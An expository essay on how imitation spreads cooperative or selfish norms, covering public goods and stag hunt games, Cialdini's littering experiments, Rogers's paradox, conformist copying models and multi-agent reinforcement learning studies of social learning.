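# Imitation and Cooperation: What an Agent Should Copy When Common Behaviour Is Not Good Behaviour

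## Imitation, norms and social dilemmas

An agent imitates another when it observes the other's behaviour and adopts it. An agent can be any person, animal or computer program that chooses between actions. Children pick up gestures by imitation, and new employees pick up the habits of an office. Copying saves an agent from having to work things out alone, so a useful practice can spread through a population much faster than if each member had to discover it independently. Cooperative practices, such as sharing food or cleaning a common kitchen, can spread in this way, but so can uncooperative ones, such as leaving the kitchen dirty.

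The problem is worst in a social dilemma, where each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all earn more if all cooperate. Cooperating means bearing a cost to benefit the group, while a defector enjoys the benefit without bearing the cost. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, give the example of an ordinary queue. While the others wait in line, anyone can gain by pushing in. Once everybody pushes, nobody gets served sooner on average, the crush is unpleasant, and the one person who still waits politely waits longest. A newcomer who copies the people in front will stand in line at an orderly counter and push at a disorderly one, so this kind of copying preserves whichever behaviour is already common.

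### Imitation, emulation and trial and error

Psychologists often use "imitation" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers today say that an observer imitates a demonstrator (the agent it observes) only if its body movements have the same form as the demonstrator's. If a father picks up a toy block with his whole hand and his daughter then picks one up with her fingertips, she has not imitated him in this sense. Even a matching grip would be weak evidence of imitation, since she might have used it anyway. Experimenters therefore show one grip on some trials and the other grip on the rest, and check whether the child's grip changes with the demonstrator's.

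Emulation means reproducing a result by any method the observer chooses. Someone who sees a fork push a potato across a plate can get a potato to the same spot without holding the fork the same way. Learning by trial and error needs no demonstrator, because the agent tries things and repeats what worked.

An experiment on 14-month-old infants, by Gergely and colleagues, shows how observers move between the first two. A demonstrator switched on a light box by touching it with her forehead. When her hands had been free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she had been holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did, perhaps because the blanket explained the odd method and left the light as the only thing worth copying. Lopes, Melo and colleagues, in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, reproduced this pattern in an artificial agent that picks the action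 with the highest value of

Q = λ_B·Q_B + λ_E·Q_E + λ_I·Q_I.

Q_B is the agent's baseline preference for the action that takes least energy. Q_E scores an action by how well it brings about the observed end state, and Q_I by how well it fits the goal the agent infers from the demonstration. The weights on these terms, λ_B, λ_E and λ_I, add up to 1. An agent with all its weight on λ_E is a pure emulator, one with all its weight on λ_I is an imitator, and one with all its weight on λ_B ignores the demonstrator. In the simulation, a simple weighting is enough to produce the infants' behaviour, but this doesn't show that infants use one.

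The narrow sense of imitation is of little use for cooperation, because paying into a common fund involves no particular bodily movement. Imitation, or copying, therefore has the broad sense here of adopting a behaviour because one has observed another agent perform it. The observation must be a reason for the behaviour, so two people who independently work out that tax evasion saves them money have not copied one another, even if they act alike.

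Emulation requires more knowledge than imitation, since an emulator has to know which actions lead to which results. Many peoples of Africa and South America make cassava, a plant that contains cyanide, safe to eat through a long sequence of cutting, soaking and drying, and the encyclopedia notes that they do so with little insight into why it works. Faithful copying is a good policy there. For other tasks, an observer can learn enough from the finished product. In an experiment by Caldwell and Millen, successive groups built taller towers of raw spaghetti, and those who saw only the previous group's tower improved as much as those who had watched it being built. Cooperation rarely leaves a product that observers can learn from in this way, because a group's result depends on everyone's actions together and may not reveal who contributed.

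### Two kinds of norm

A newcomer to a group can learn how many members do something and how many approve of it. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) calls the first the descriptive norm and the second the injunctive norm. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of. Descriptive norms influence people as evidence, since something everyone does is probably sensible. The paper grants that people who copy the majority will usually choose well and with little effort. Injunctive norms are backed by rewards or punishments from other people.

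Many people litter, for example, even though hardly anyone approves of it. In their first experiment, the researchers put a large handbill under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital garage and watched what 139 returning drivers did with it. Every two hours, they alternated between clearing the garage of all litter and strewing it with wrappers, cups and cigarette ends. Drivers presumably disapproved of littering equally in both conditions, but 11% threw the handbill on the ground in the clean garage, compared with 41% in the littered one.

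Half of the drivers also passed an accomplice of the experimenters, who dropped a handbill in front of them. In the littered garage, 32% of drivers who had seen nobody litter dropped litter themselves, compared with 54% of those who had seen the accomplice. In the clean garage, littering fell from 14% to 6%, whereas it should have risen if people copied the last act they saw. The researchers suggest that the accomplice drew attention to the floor, and that a clean floor showed drivers that many people had not littered. If so, the drivers were guided by how common littering was and gave little weight to the one person they saw do it. The effect of the dirty floor is much better supported than the fall in the clean garage, which is weak evidence by itself because it was not statistically significant. A second experiment, at an amusement park, found a similar fall, from 18% on a spotless path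 to 10% on a path with one handbill lying on it, but this was not significant either.

### The public goods game

Economists study social dilemmas with the public goods game, and one version of it can serve as a running example. Four players receive 20 units each. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, how much to keep and how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including those who put in nothing. Every unit in the pool therefore returns 0.4 units to each player. These are the numbers that Fehr and Gächter used in their laboratory, with the payoff to player *i* written as

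π_i = 20 − g_i + 0.4 × (g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4),

where g_i is the contribution of player *i*.

The dilemma can be read off the formula. A player who contributes one more unit gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6 that does not depend on what anyone else does. The same unit pays out 1.6 to the four players together, so the group gains 0.6. A player who cares only about its own payoff should contribute nothing, and a group that wants the largest total should have everyone contribute everything. If players either contribute all 20 units or keep them, there are five possible outcomes:

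| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Each player earns 32 if everyone contributes and 20 if nobody does. If one player free rides while the other three contribute, the free rider earns 44 and the contributors earn 24 each.

In any mixed group in this table, a free rider earns 20 units more than a contributor. An imitator that compares incomes sees this gap and can easily mistake it for what a contributor would gain by switching. A contributor who switches gains only 12 units (from 32 to 44, say, or from 24 to 36), because it keeps its 20 units but loses the 8 they had been returning to it from the pool. Its switch also lowers the income of each of the other three players by 8 units, which does not appear in its own income.

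In the laboratory, people who play this game repeatedly, with no means of punishing one another, end up near the bottom of the table. By the tenth and last period, between 53% and 75% of Fehr and Gächter's participants contributed nothing, and the rest contributed little. Selfishness may have spread by imitation, but the experiment cannot show whether it did. After each period the participants learned only their group's total contribution, so they could work out what the others had given on average, but not who had given what. Some may have followed the falling average, while others may have learned from their own earnings that they earned more by keeping the money.

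### Games in which copying is safer

People sometimes do well to act alike in situations that are not social dilemmas, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. The philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) brought game theory to this subject, reduced such cases to a game. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates it in its simplest form, in which two players choose between A and B, and each gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. Game theorists call this a pure coordination game. If a share *p* of drivers keeps to the right and a newcomer meets a driver at random, driving on the right earns the newcomer *p* on average, and driving on the left earns 1 − *p*. The right is therefore better exactly when more than half of the drivers use it. Copying the majority is best both for the newcomer and for everyone it meets.

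The solution that a population settles on is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that most theories of convention hold that some alternative would have been equally good, as driving on the left would be. A newcomer only needs to know which side most people drive on, because nothing else makes one side better than the other. A convention can also acquire moral force. Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone point out in *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions* that people regard a driver on the wrong side as reckless, not just unconventional. The descriptive and injunctive norms then favour the same behaviour.

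The stag hunt lies between the road and the public goods game. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a deer together, but any of them may leave his post to chase a passing hare. In the two-player version in Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), a hunter gets 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, 4 for hunting stag if the other does too, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Cooperating is better than hunting hare, but only if the other hunter cooperates too. If a share *p* of possible partners hunts stag, hunting stag yields 4*p* on average, which exceeds 3 only when *p* is above three quarters.

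Copying the majority is fairly safe in a stag hunt, with two exceptions. The first is when only a small majority hunts stag. If 60% of the population does, someone who copies them earns 2.4 on average and would have earned 3 from hares, though if enough others also copy the majority, the share rises past three quarters and hunting stag becomes the better choice. The second is when the majority hunts hare. Copying it is then prudent, but it keeps everyone at 3 when they could have had 4. Larger hunts are harder still. If a hunt needs all four hunters and each independently chooses stag with probability *p*, a stag hunter succeeds with probability *p*³, and *p* has to exceed about 0.91 before the stag is worth the risk. Skyrms cites David Hume on the same difficulty, that a thousand people cannot agree to drain a meadow the way two neighbours can.

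The public goods game has no such threshold. A player earns 12 units more by keeping the 20 units than by contributing them, whether three others contribute or none do. The number of others who contribute does not affect whether contributing is good for the individual or whether it is good for the group.

### What "good for the group" means

For these comparisons, a behaviour is socially desirable if its general adoption would give the group a higher total payoff than the alternative. Contributing qualifies in the public goods game, where the totals are 128 units against 80. Stag hunting also qualifies, with 8 per pair against 6 for hare hunting, but only if adoption is general, because a stag hunter paired with a hare hunter earn a total of only 3.

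The definition is crude because it treats each unit as worth the same to whoever receives it and ignores how the total is divided. If the four players follow a rule that the newest member contributes everything and the other three keep their money, the total is 92. It would be 80 if nobody contributed, so the rule meets the definition when contributing nothing is the only alternative. But the newcomer earns 8, less than the 20 they would have had without the rule, while the others earn 28 each.

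The definition also counts only the members of the group, so somebody has to decide who belongs to it. Fehr and Gächter mention workers on piece rates who punish colleagues for breaking informal production quotas. A quota that holds output down may well benefit the workers but harm their employer and its customers. Hawkins and colleagues mention that some British and German soldiers in the First World War tacitly agreed not to fire on men who were retrieving the wounded. This was good for the men in both trenches, but a general who counted only his own army's advantage might have judged it differently.

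A norm's survival also does not show that it is desirable, even in this limited sense. Many persistent norms are inefficient, and some are widely unpopular among the people who follow them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*.

An imitator seldom knows the payoff table. It sees what others do and how many do it, and sometimes it learns what they earn. Bravo (2008), in *Imitation and Cooperation in Different Helping Games*, takes from anthropology the two rules that people seem to follow most, which are to imitate the majority and to imitate the successful. He also notes that imitation can spread egoism where egoists do better and cooperation where cooperators have gathered in clusters. An observer of the group with three contributors and one free rider will contribute if it copies the majority, but keep its money if it copies the highest earner. In a group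 with one contributor and three free riders, both rules lead it to defect, although contributing would still add the same 12 units to the group's total. Which of the things an observer can see, if any, should decide what it copies?

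## Whether norms can spread without copying

An agent that never copied anyone would not have to choose between copying the majority and copying the highest earner, and it would never pick up a bad habit from its neighbours. It might not pick up any norms either. Chudek and Henrich, in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, and Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021), in *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation*, trace large-scale human cooperation to norms that people learn from one another. (By a norm they mean a standard of behaviour that a community both shares and enforces.) Their reviews supply the material for an argument that copying is indispensable, which runs roughly as follows:

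1. A norm often brings no benefit until many agents follow it, so one agent experimenting alone will not discover it.
2. Many norms are opaque, meaning that the people who follow them cannot say what they are for, so nobody could work them out afresh.
3. Populations turn over, so newcomers have to acquire a norm from whoever is already there, or it dies out.

All of this is true of a good many norms, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow.

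### Norms that pay only once they are common

In the stag hunt, where a hare is worth 3 and a shared stag 4, someone who tries for stag when only one hunter in ten does so will earn 0.4 on average and soon go back to hares. Chudek and Henrich describe the same pattern in formal models of cooperation based on reputation, punishment or signalling. Cooperative strategies can't spread while they are rare, but they persist once they are common.

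Copying does no better at the start, though. If nine in ten agents hunt hares, an agent that copies the majority hunts hares too, and one that copies a random neighbour probably does. Chudek and Henrich accept that something else has to start a costly norm, such as chance fluctuations or a group split that leaves many cooperators together. Copying can help at that point, because a prestigious leader whom others copy can start a new norm in a small group. But people can also agree on a plan, as Hume's two neighbours do when they drain their meadow.

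Once a norm is common, an agent can often find it by trial and error. When nine in ten hunt stag, hunting stag earns 3.6, and a newcomer who tries both options will notice that stag earns more. In the public goods game, a player always earns more by keeping its money unless there are sanctions, but these can make contributing the better choice. If each of three contributors takes 5 units from a fourth player who keeps its money (ignoring the cost of punishing), the free rider gains 12 units by not contributing but loses 15 in fines, so it will learn to contribute even if it never watches the others. If only two of them impose the fine, it loses 10 and continues to free ride.

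This arithmetic does not depend on the common pool. The same three fines would lead the newcomer to burn 12 units in a ceremony. Chudek and Henrich stress that a behaviour's stability depends only on what a person gives up to perform it, and that groups can sustain behaviour that benefits nobody. Their examples include reshaping infants' skulls and eating dead relatives, which spreads disease. Learning from sanctions therefore has the same weakness as copying the majority, because it leads newcomers to whatever norm the group already enforces.

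### Practices that nobody can explain

Henrich and Muthukrishna mention European explorers who got lost in Australia, Panama and the Arctic and could not survive where local people lived comfortably. People are not born knowing how to detoxify plants, make clothing or find water, and one person usually can't work these things out in time. Children seem to behave accordingly. Chudek and Henrich report that children from diverse societies copy steps that look unnecessary, even though they can leave them out, while chimpanzees in the same experiments drop those steps. If a child doesn't know which steps in a recipe matter, copying them all avoids leaving out one that does.

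This argument is strong for techniques like preparing cassava but weaker for cooperative norms, many of which are not opaque. Most people in a queue could say what queueing is for, and villagers who limit their fishing usually know why.

In *What Can Imitation Do for Cooperation?*, Heyes distinguishes copying how a body moves from copying how objects move. Her hunch is that someone learning to make pots would do better to watch the clay than the potter's hands, and she suggests tracking learners' eyes to find out what they watch. She thinks copying body movements is probably indispensable for learning gestures and ritual dances, which often involve no object. These skills help groups communicate and build trust. Someone who watches the clay is still copying in the broad sense, so her point narrows the kind of copying that techniques require but doesn't remove the need for it.

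Heyes also defends copying without understanding. Learners who keep only the steps that make sense to them tend to reinvent a practice and lose parts of it, whereas "dumb" copiers pass it on whole. Dumb copiers need not reproduce every accident, such as a sneeze, because a learner who watches many demonstrations will see which steps recur. Copying the whole practice is an advantage if it removes cyanide from food, but dumb copiers will preserve a harmful custom just as faithfully.

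### Newcomers

As groups lose and gain members, newcomers have to learn local norms from somebody, but they can do so without copying. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe an experiment by House and colleagues (2020) with 833 children in eight populations, from Tanzanian hunter-gatherers to city dwellers in Berlin. Each child chose either to take two rewards and leave an anonymous partner with none, or to take one and leave the partner one. Beforehand, the child watched a video in which an adult from the same community said that the equal choice was good and the other bad, or the reverse, or that both were fine.

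In all eight populations, the children's choices moved toward the standard they had heard an adult state, without their needing to see anyone share. As the children grew older, their choices also came closer to what adults in their own society considered correct, so choices in different societies diverged. Copying, instruction or scolding may each explain some of this change with age, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

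### Instruction, law, sanctions and reasoning

A norm can reach people who have never seen anyone follow it. On 3 September 1967, the Swedish government ordered drivers to switch from the left side of the road to the right, and on the first morning there was no Swedish majority to copy. Such cases are probably unusual. According to Henrich and Muthukrishna, formal institutions arise when decision makers clarify and standardise informal norms, often by writing them down. Much law therefore depends on norms that had already spread in some other way, probably by copying.

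Sanctions need people willing to impose them. Punishing requires some sacrifice, so a person who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others comes out ahead, and if everyone does this the sanctions disappear. Copying may help here. Chudek and Henrich note that a tendency to copy the majority may be too weak to make people cooperate, or even punish defectors, because both require a large sacrifice. It can still be strong enough to keep people punishing those who fail to punish, where the sacrifice is small, and this sustains both the punishment of defectors and cooperation. But they also describe a common fund for punishment, like a police force, which needs no copying and sustains itself by punishing people who don't pay into it.

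In the public goods game, reasoning identifies the socially desirable behaviour but gives a selfish player no motive for it. In a stag hunt, reasoning can give a player a motive to hunt stag, but only if the player expects enough others to do so, and that expectation usually comes from observing them. Observing others to predict what they will do is different from copying them, although the resulting behaviour may look the same.

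Instruction depends indirectly on copying, because children learn the words of their language from other people. But nearly everything people do depends on copying in this sense, so this explains little about how a particular norm spreads. A computer program can acquire a norm without even this indirect copying, since a designer can write the norm into its code.

So norms can spread without copying. But without it, people would lose most practices that nobody can explain or put into words, and many other norms would spread more slowly. Copying requires little effort from the demonstrator, who doesn't have to teach or punish anyone, or even know that somebody is watching.

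### Rogers's result

Copying that takes little effort need not make a population better off. Rogers (1988) showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* with an imaginary species, the snerdwump. Its environment is always in one of two states, and the right behaviour is different in each. The right behaviour adds *b* to an animal's baseline fitness *w* (roughly, its expected number of offspring), and the wrong one subtracts *b*. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability *u*, after which the two states are equally likely.

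Some snerdwumps are individual learners. They investigate the environment and always find the right behaviour, but the effort uses up a share *c* of the benefit, so their fitness is

w_I = w + b(1 − c).

The others are imitators. An imitator copies a random member of the previous generation, at no cost in the simplest version. That animal may itself have copied somebody, who copied somebody else, and so on back to an individual learner. If a share *p* of the population imitates, the chance that the original discovery lies exactly τ generations back is p^(τ−1)(1 − p). The discovery is still good if nothing has disturbed the environment since, which has probability (1 − u)^τ. If something has, the copied behaviour is as likely to be wrong as right, and its expected benefit is zero. Adding up the possibilities for every τ gives the imitator's fitness:

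w_S = w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

Rogers drew his graph with *w* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.8, which means that investigating is expensive and the environment very unstable. The formulas then yield these values:

| Share of imitators | Fitness of an imitator | Fitness of an individual learner | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
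| 5 in 9 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| all | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

A rare imitator does well because nearly everyone it might copy has just investigated. Natural selection therefore increases the share of imitators. As they multiply, they copy one another more often and their information gets older, until they make up five in nine of the population and do no better than individual learners. The population then averages 1.10, the same as if nobody could copy. The average is slightly higher before that point, for example at 30% imitators, but imitators are still doing better than individual learners there, so their share keeps growing.

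Other numbers give the same outcome as long as individual learners do equally well however many there are, and imitators do better than individual learners when imitators are rare and worse when they are common. Other researchers later called this Rogers's paradox, because people generally credit culture for human success.

An individual learner in this model resembles a contributor to the public goods game, because it puts effort into gathering information that others use without making that effort. But free riders do better than contributors however many others free ride, whereas imitators do worse than individual learners once too few animals investigate. Some individual learners therefore survive at the equilibrium, while contributors can disappear.

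Rogers concluded that if human culture is useful, it must be because of something his model leaves out, and he listed some candidates. The imitators in his model don't prefer successful demonstrators, don't improve what they copy, and don't check whether the available information is any good before relying on it. He also warned that the model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, because it assumes that the payoff of a behaviour doesn't depend on how many others adopt it. That assumption may be fair for foraging, but it clearly fails for stag hunting and for any norm that others enforce.

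### Checking what one has copied

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposed a solution, the critical social learner, which copies first and investigates for itself only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. *Model 18*, an online tutorial that rebuilds Rogers's model as a simulation, helps show why this works. Baseline fitness is 1 and the correct behaviour adds 1. Investigating reduces fitness by 0.2 and succeeds half the time, so an individual learner averages 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. The environment changes in about one generation in ten. With only individual learners and random imitators, about 80% of the population eventually imitates, and average fitness does not rise above 1.3.

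A critical learner gets 2 when it copies the correct behaviour and averages 1.3 otherwise. It therefore never does worse on average than an individual learner, and it does better whenever there is somebody worth copying. Critical learners replace both other types. Enquist and colleagues found that the strategy remains competitive unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is very changeable, or copying takes much more effort than investigating.

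Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid. They compared a population that mixed freely with one in which individuals copied only their neighbours and offspring settled next to their parents. Critical learning usually resolved Rogers's paradox, as did investigating first and copying only after a failure, but under some conditions random copying beat both. On the grid, random copying sometimes spread even though it pushed average fitness below that of a population in which everybody learned alone, which is a worse result than Rogers found.

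This escape works only if an agent can recognise that it has copied something bad. Rendell and colleagues assume that an individual can tell when a behaviour does not suit its environment, even if it doesn't know what would. This is reasonable when the behaviour is eating a mushroom that makes people ill. In a social dilemma, an agent that judges a behaviour by its own payoff will misjudge it. If the other three members of its group contribute, an agent that copies a free rider earns 44 instead of the 32 it would earn by contributing, so it has no reason to be dissatisfied. If it copies a contributor, it will find that it could have earned more by keeping its money. A critical learner that judges this way will reach defection more reliably than an agent that copies at random.

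*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) extends the model to a population that can also learn from an AI system. Its 1,000 simulated people could investigate, copy someone at random, or consult a system whose knowledge always matched the population's average. Using the system carried no penalty, but the population's long-run average was 0.58 on the paper's measure, the same as when everyone investigated alone. Lowering the penalty for using the system relative to copying other people did not help. As in Rogers's model, this is because the system only passes on what individual learners find out, and its availability reduces the number of individual learners. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) includes a simulation with three AI systems, in which matching each learner to a particular agent to learn from raised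 the population above this baseline. Both models are very simple, and their agents learn facts about the world, not how to treat one another.

### Copying among artificial agents

*A categorization of simulation works on norms* (Savarimuthu and Cranefield, 2009) surveys studies that use simulated agents to examine how norms arise, and groups them by stage in a norm's life, from creation through spread to enforcement. Designers can impose a norm on the agents, or the agents can develop one among themselves. Imitation is one of several ways norms spread in these simulations.

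*Learning to Be Thoughtless* (Epstein, 2001) presents an influential model in which agents sit in a ring and each drives on either the left or the right. An agent looks at the neighbours within a certain distance on both sides and adopts whatever most of them do. It widens its view if looking a little further would show a different mix of left and right, and narrows its view if looking less far would show the same mix. The ring settles into stretches of left-side drivers and stretches of right-side drivers, with long stable periods broken by sudden shifts. Agents in the middle of a stretch look at very few neighbours, while those near a border look further. Epstein argues that people think less about a norm the more firmly it is established.

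Driving is a coordination game, so these thoughtless agents lose nothing by conforming inside a stretch. They could also have coordinated without imitation. An agent that remembers only how its own encounters went will find that the more common side works more often and will move to it. In simulations, whole populations have settled on a side through this kind of private trial and error.

In a social dilemma, the same method can also spread selfish behaviour without copying. A reinforcement learner is a program that tries actions and repeats those that brought it reward. If its only reward is its own payoff in the public goods game, where keeping a unit always earns it more than contributing it, it will tend to learn to contribute nothing. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind observed something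 similar in a more complex game. Two agents collected apples, and each had a beam that could knock the other out of the game for a while. When apples were scarce, the agents learned to use the beam more, though nobody had shown them how.

*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse et al., 2020) tested whether reinforcement learners would discover copying by themselves. Agents in a grid world earned rewards by visiting several goals in a hidden order and lost points for mistakes. An expert that knew the order moved around the same grid. Ordinary reinforcement learners mostly failed to learn from it. They learned to follow the expert only after the researchers adjusted the training environment and also trained them to predict what they would see next. These agents could then take cues from experts in unfamiliar environments. Agents that trained partly with experts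 and partly alone could still find the goals in order when no expert was there.

Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind took this further in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a version of which appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2023. Their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in three-dimensional worlds full of obstacles. They learned to follow an expert and to keep repeating its route after it had disappeared. They could also follow a human player, although they had trained without human demonstrations. Since then, researchers have largely turned to agents built on language models, which have absorbed a great deal of human behaviour from text before they meet another agent.

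In both projects, the agents copied a route. The same order earned the expert and the follower the same reward, so the expert's success was good evidence of what the follower should do. Following also took nothing away from the expert or anyone else. Because the agents shared goals in this way, copying whoever knew the route was safe, and there was no reason to ask whether the behaviour was good for the group.

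Leibo, Köster and colleagues argue in *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?* (2022) that designers need to build in very little to get imitation, because in the right environment it emerges from ordinary trial and error. Heyes makes a related point about infants. In one study she cites, mothers smiled and encouraged their infants when the infants copied them. In another, infants who were rewarded more for imitating did it more often and copied a wider range of actions. Agents may therefore learn to copy because copying is rewarded. Such an agent will follow an expert to the next sphere, but in a public goods game it has the same reason to copy a free rider.

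## Copying what is common

A newcomer can usually see how many people do something long before finding out what anyone earns by it. Choosing what to copy by how many others do it is called frequency-based copying. The simplest method is to pick a member of the group at random and do the same. If 60% of members contribute to a common fund, a newcomer using this method will contribute with a probability of 60%, so the share of contributors stays the same on average. In conformist copying, agents adopt the majority behaviour with a probability greater than its share of the group. If 60% of members contribute, more than 60% of conformist newcomers will too, and the same applies to free riding when most members free ride.

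Conformist copying means adopting the most common behaviour more often than its share of the group, which is narrower than conformity in everyday speech. In Solomon Asch's experiments, participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing a group of accomplices agree on a plainly wrong answer. Endress and Ahmed (2022), in *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, point out that 26% of the participants never went along with the group and that 68% of the trials showed no sign of conformity. Someone who copied a random person in the room would have gone along every time, since all the others gave the wrong answer. The group clearly influenced many participants, but they adopted its answer less often than random copying would have produced, so this was not conformist copying.

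### The arithmetic of conformity

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) founded much of the mathematical work on this subject, described conformist copying with the rule

p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Here *p* is the share of cooperators before a round of copying, *p*′ is their share afterwards, and *D* is the strength of conformity, between 0 and 1.

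The rule follows if each agent looks at three random members of the population. When all three do the same thing, the agent does it too. When two of the three cooperate, a conformist cooperates with probability (2 + *D*)/3, compared with 2/3 for an agent that copies one of them at random. When only one cooperates, the conformist's probability is (1 − *D*)/3 instead of 1/3. Averaging over all possible samples of three gives the formula. At *D* = 1, the agent always sides with the majority of its sample, and at *D* = 0 it copies at random.

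The factor (2p − 1) is positive when cooperators are in the majority and negative when they are in the minority. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the population is evenly split, and it shrinks to zero as everyone comes to behave alike. With *D* = 0.3 and 60% of the population cooperating, the change in one round is 0.3 × 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.0144, so the share of cooperators rises to 61.4%. If 40% cooperate, the share falls by the same amount, to 38.6%. A population that starts at 60% reaches 83% after ten rounds and passes 90% after thirteen, while one that starts at 40% drops below 10% after thirteen.

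The formula works the same way if *p* is the share of defectors. Conformist copying makes the more common behaviour even more common, whether that behaviour helps or harms the group.

In a social dilemma, defectors also earn more, and some agents will notice. A simple way to include this is to give cooperators a constant disadvantage *s*:

p′ = p + p(1 − p)[D(2p − 1) − s].

Cooperation then grows only if the expression in square brackets is positive, that is, if D(2p − 1) is greater than *s*. Solving for *p* gives the share of cooperators above which cooperation grows:

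p* = (1 + s/D)/2.

*D* has to be greater than *s*. Otherwise *p** is at least 1, and even a population made up almost entirely of cooperators will lose them. With *D* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1, the threshold is two thirds. The table gives the share of cooperators after one round:

| Cooperators now | Conformity only | Disadvantage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38.6% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| 60% | 61.4% | 57.6% | 59.0% |
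| 70% | 72.5% | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| 90% | 92.2% | 89.1% | 91.3% |

When 60% of agents cooperate, conformity favours cooperation, but cooperation still declines. At 40%, conformity makes cooperation fall faster than it would if agents considered only payoffs.

The values of *D* and *s* are made up for illustration. A constant *s* fits the public goods game in one respect, since the gain from free riding is also constant. The formula also quantifies Chudek and Henrich's point that conformity can keep people punishing those who fail to punish, where the sacrifice is small. If *s* is 0.01, the threshold falls to about 52%, so almost any majority can keep the practice going.

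### Why majorities are often right

Someone who follows the majority lets other people do the experimenting. If villagers have tried two kinds of mushroom and most now eat only one, the other kind probably made somebody ill. People drop what doesn't work for them, so a common behaviour is usually one that many people have tried and kept.

A majority can be much more reliable than its individual members. Suppose each villager has independently judged which mushroom is better, and each has a 70% chance of being right. A newcomer who copies one villager will be right 70% of the time. Copying the majority of three villagers raises this to 78%, and copying the majority of eleven raises it to 92%. This improvement depends on the villagers reaching their conclusions separately. If ten of them copied the eleventh, all eleven together are no better a guide than one, which is the problem Rogers's imitators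 had.

Copying the majority has other advantages. Endress and Ahmed note that doing what most people do makes punishment less likely, and that some tasks, such as hunting together, require everyone to act consistently. Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013), in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, add that newcomers often can't tell what other people earn, and that imitating local habits lets them adapt quickly if the best behaviour differs from place to place. Kido and Takezawa (2024) report in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* that mathematical models show natural selection favouring conformity under a wide range of conditions, especially in environments that vary over space and time. They also cite evidence of conformity in two-year-old children, other primates and birds.

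An observer who wants to follow the majority should count how many people do something, not how many times it is done, and people seem to do this. Endress and Ahmed asked 144 participants to read about a traveller who spent ten days in each of several imaginary cities. In one version of each story, he saw the same person do something on all ten days. In the other, he saw ten people do it once each. Participants thought the behaviour much more typical of the city when ten people had done it, rating it as likely 71% of the time, against 45% when one person had.

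The researchers explain this with a model of an ideal observer who assumes that people are consistent, so that someone who has worn sunglasses at the bus stop once will probably wear them again. Seeing the same person do it again therefore adds no information, but each new person does, and their evidence multiplies. With plausible numbers, seeing one person do it might make the behaviour 1.8 times as likely to be typical as to be an exception, and seeing ten people do it would make it nearly 400 times as likely. An agent that counted acts instead of people could easily mistake one busy free rider for a majority.

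All of this depends on what the trials tested. The villagers kept eating the mushroom that agreed with them, and it will agree with the newcomer too. In a public goods game, players who try both contributing their money and keeping it will find that they end up with more when they keep it. Suppose again that each of eleven players has a 70% probability of discovering this and acting on it. There is then a 92% probability that most of them will free ride. The majority is as reliable as it was in the village, but it indicates which behaviour is better for the individual, because none of the players' trials measured the 8 units that each free rider takes from every other member of the group.

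### Conformity in different games

Real populations contain both conformist and payoff-based learning, and Molleman and colleagues examined what happens as the mixture changes. In their model, a share γ of learning is conformist. The rest is payoff-based, meaning that agents tend to imitate those who earn more. They applied this model to three kinds of game.

In a social dilemma, agents that learn only from payoffs end up defecting. Once γ is high enough, general cooperation also becomes stable, because an occasional defector in a mostly cooperative group will go back to cooperating. General defection remains stable too, so the outcome depends on where the group starts. The researchers checked this in simulated groups of 30, where chance plays a large part. Without conformity, cooperation took over less often than it would have if agents had switched at random, whatever the initial number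 of cooperators. With conformity, cooperation had a better chance of taking over if it was common at the start.

Conformity makes less difference in coordination games such as the stag hunt. Both options are stable even without conformity, which only moves the boundary between them towards one half. When hunters care only about their catch, stag hunting needs more than three quarters of the population to sustain itself, but in a population of conformists a somewhat smaller majority is enough.

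Molleman and colleagues also studied evasion games, in which each option becomes less rewarding as more people choose it. For example, drivers choosing between two parallel roads into a city each want to be on the emptier one. Agents that learn from payoffs spread themselves over both options, but enough conformity drives everyone to the same one. On the roads this would greatly lower the average payoff, though in other evasion games it can raise it.

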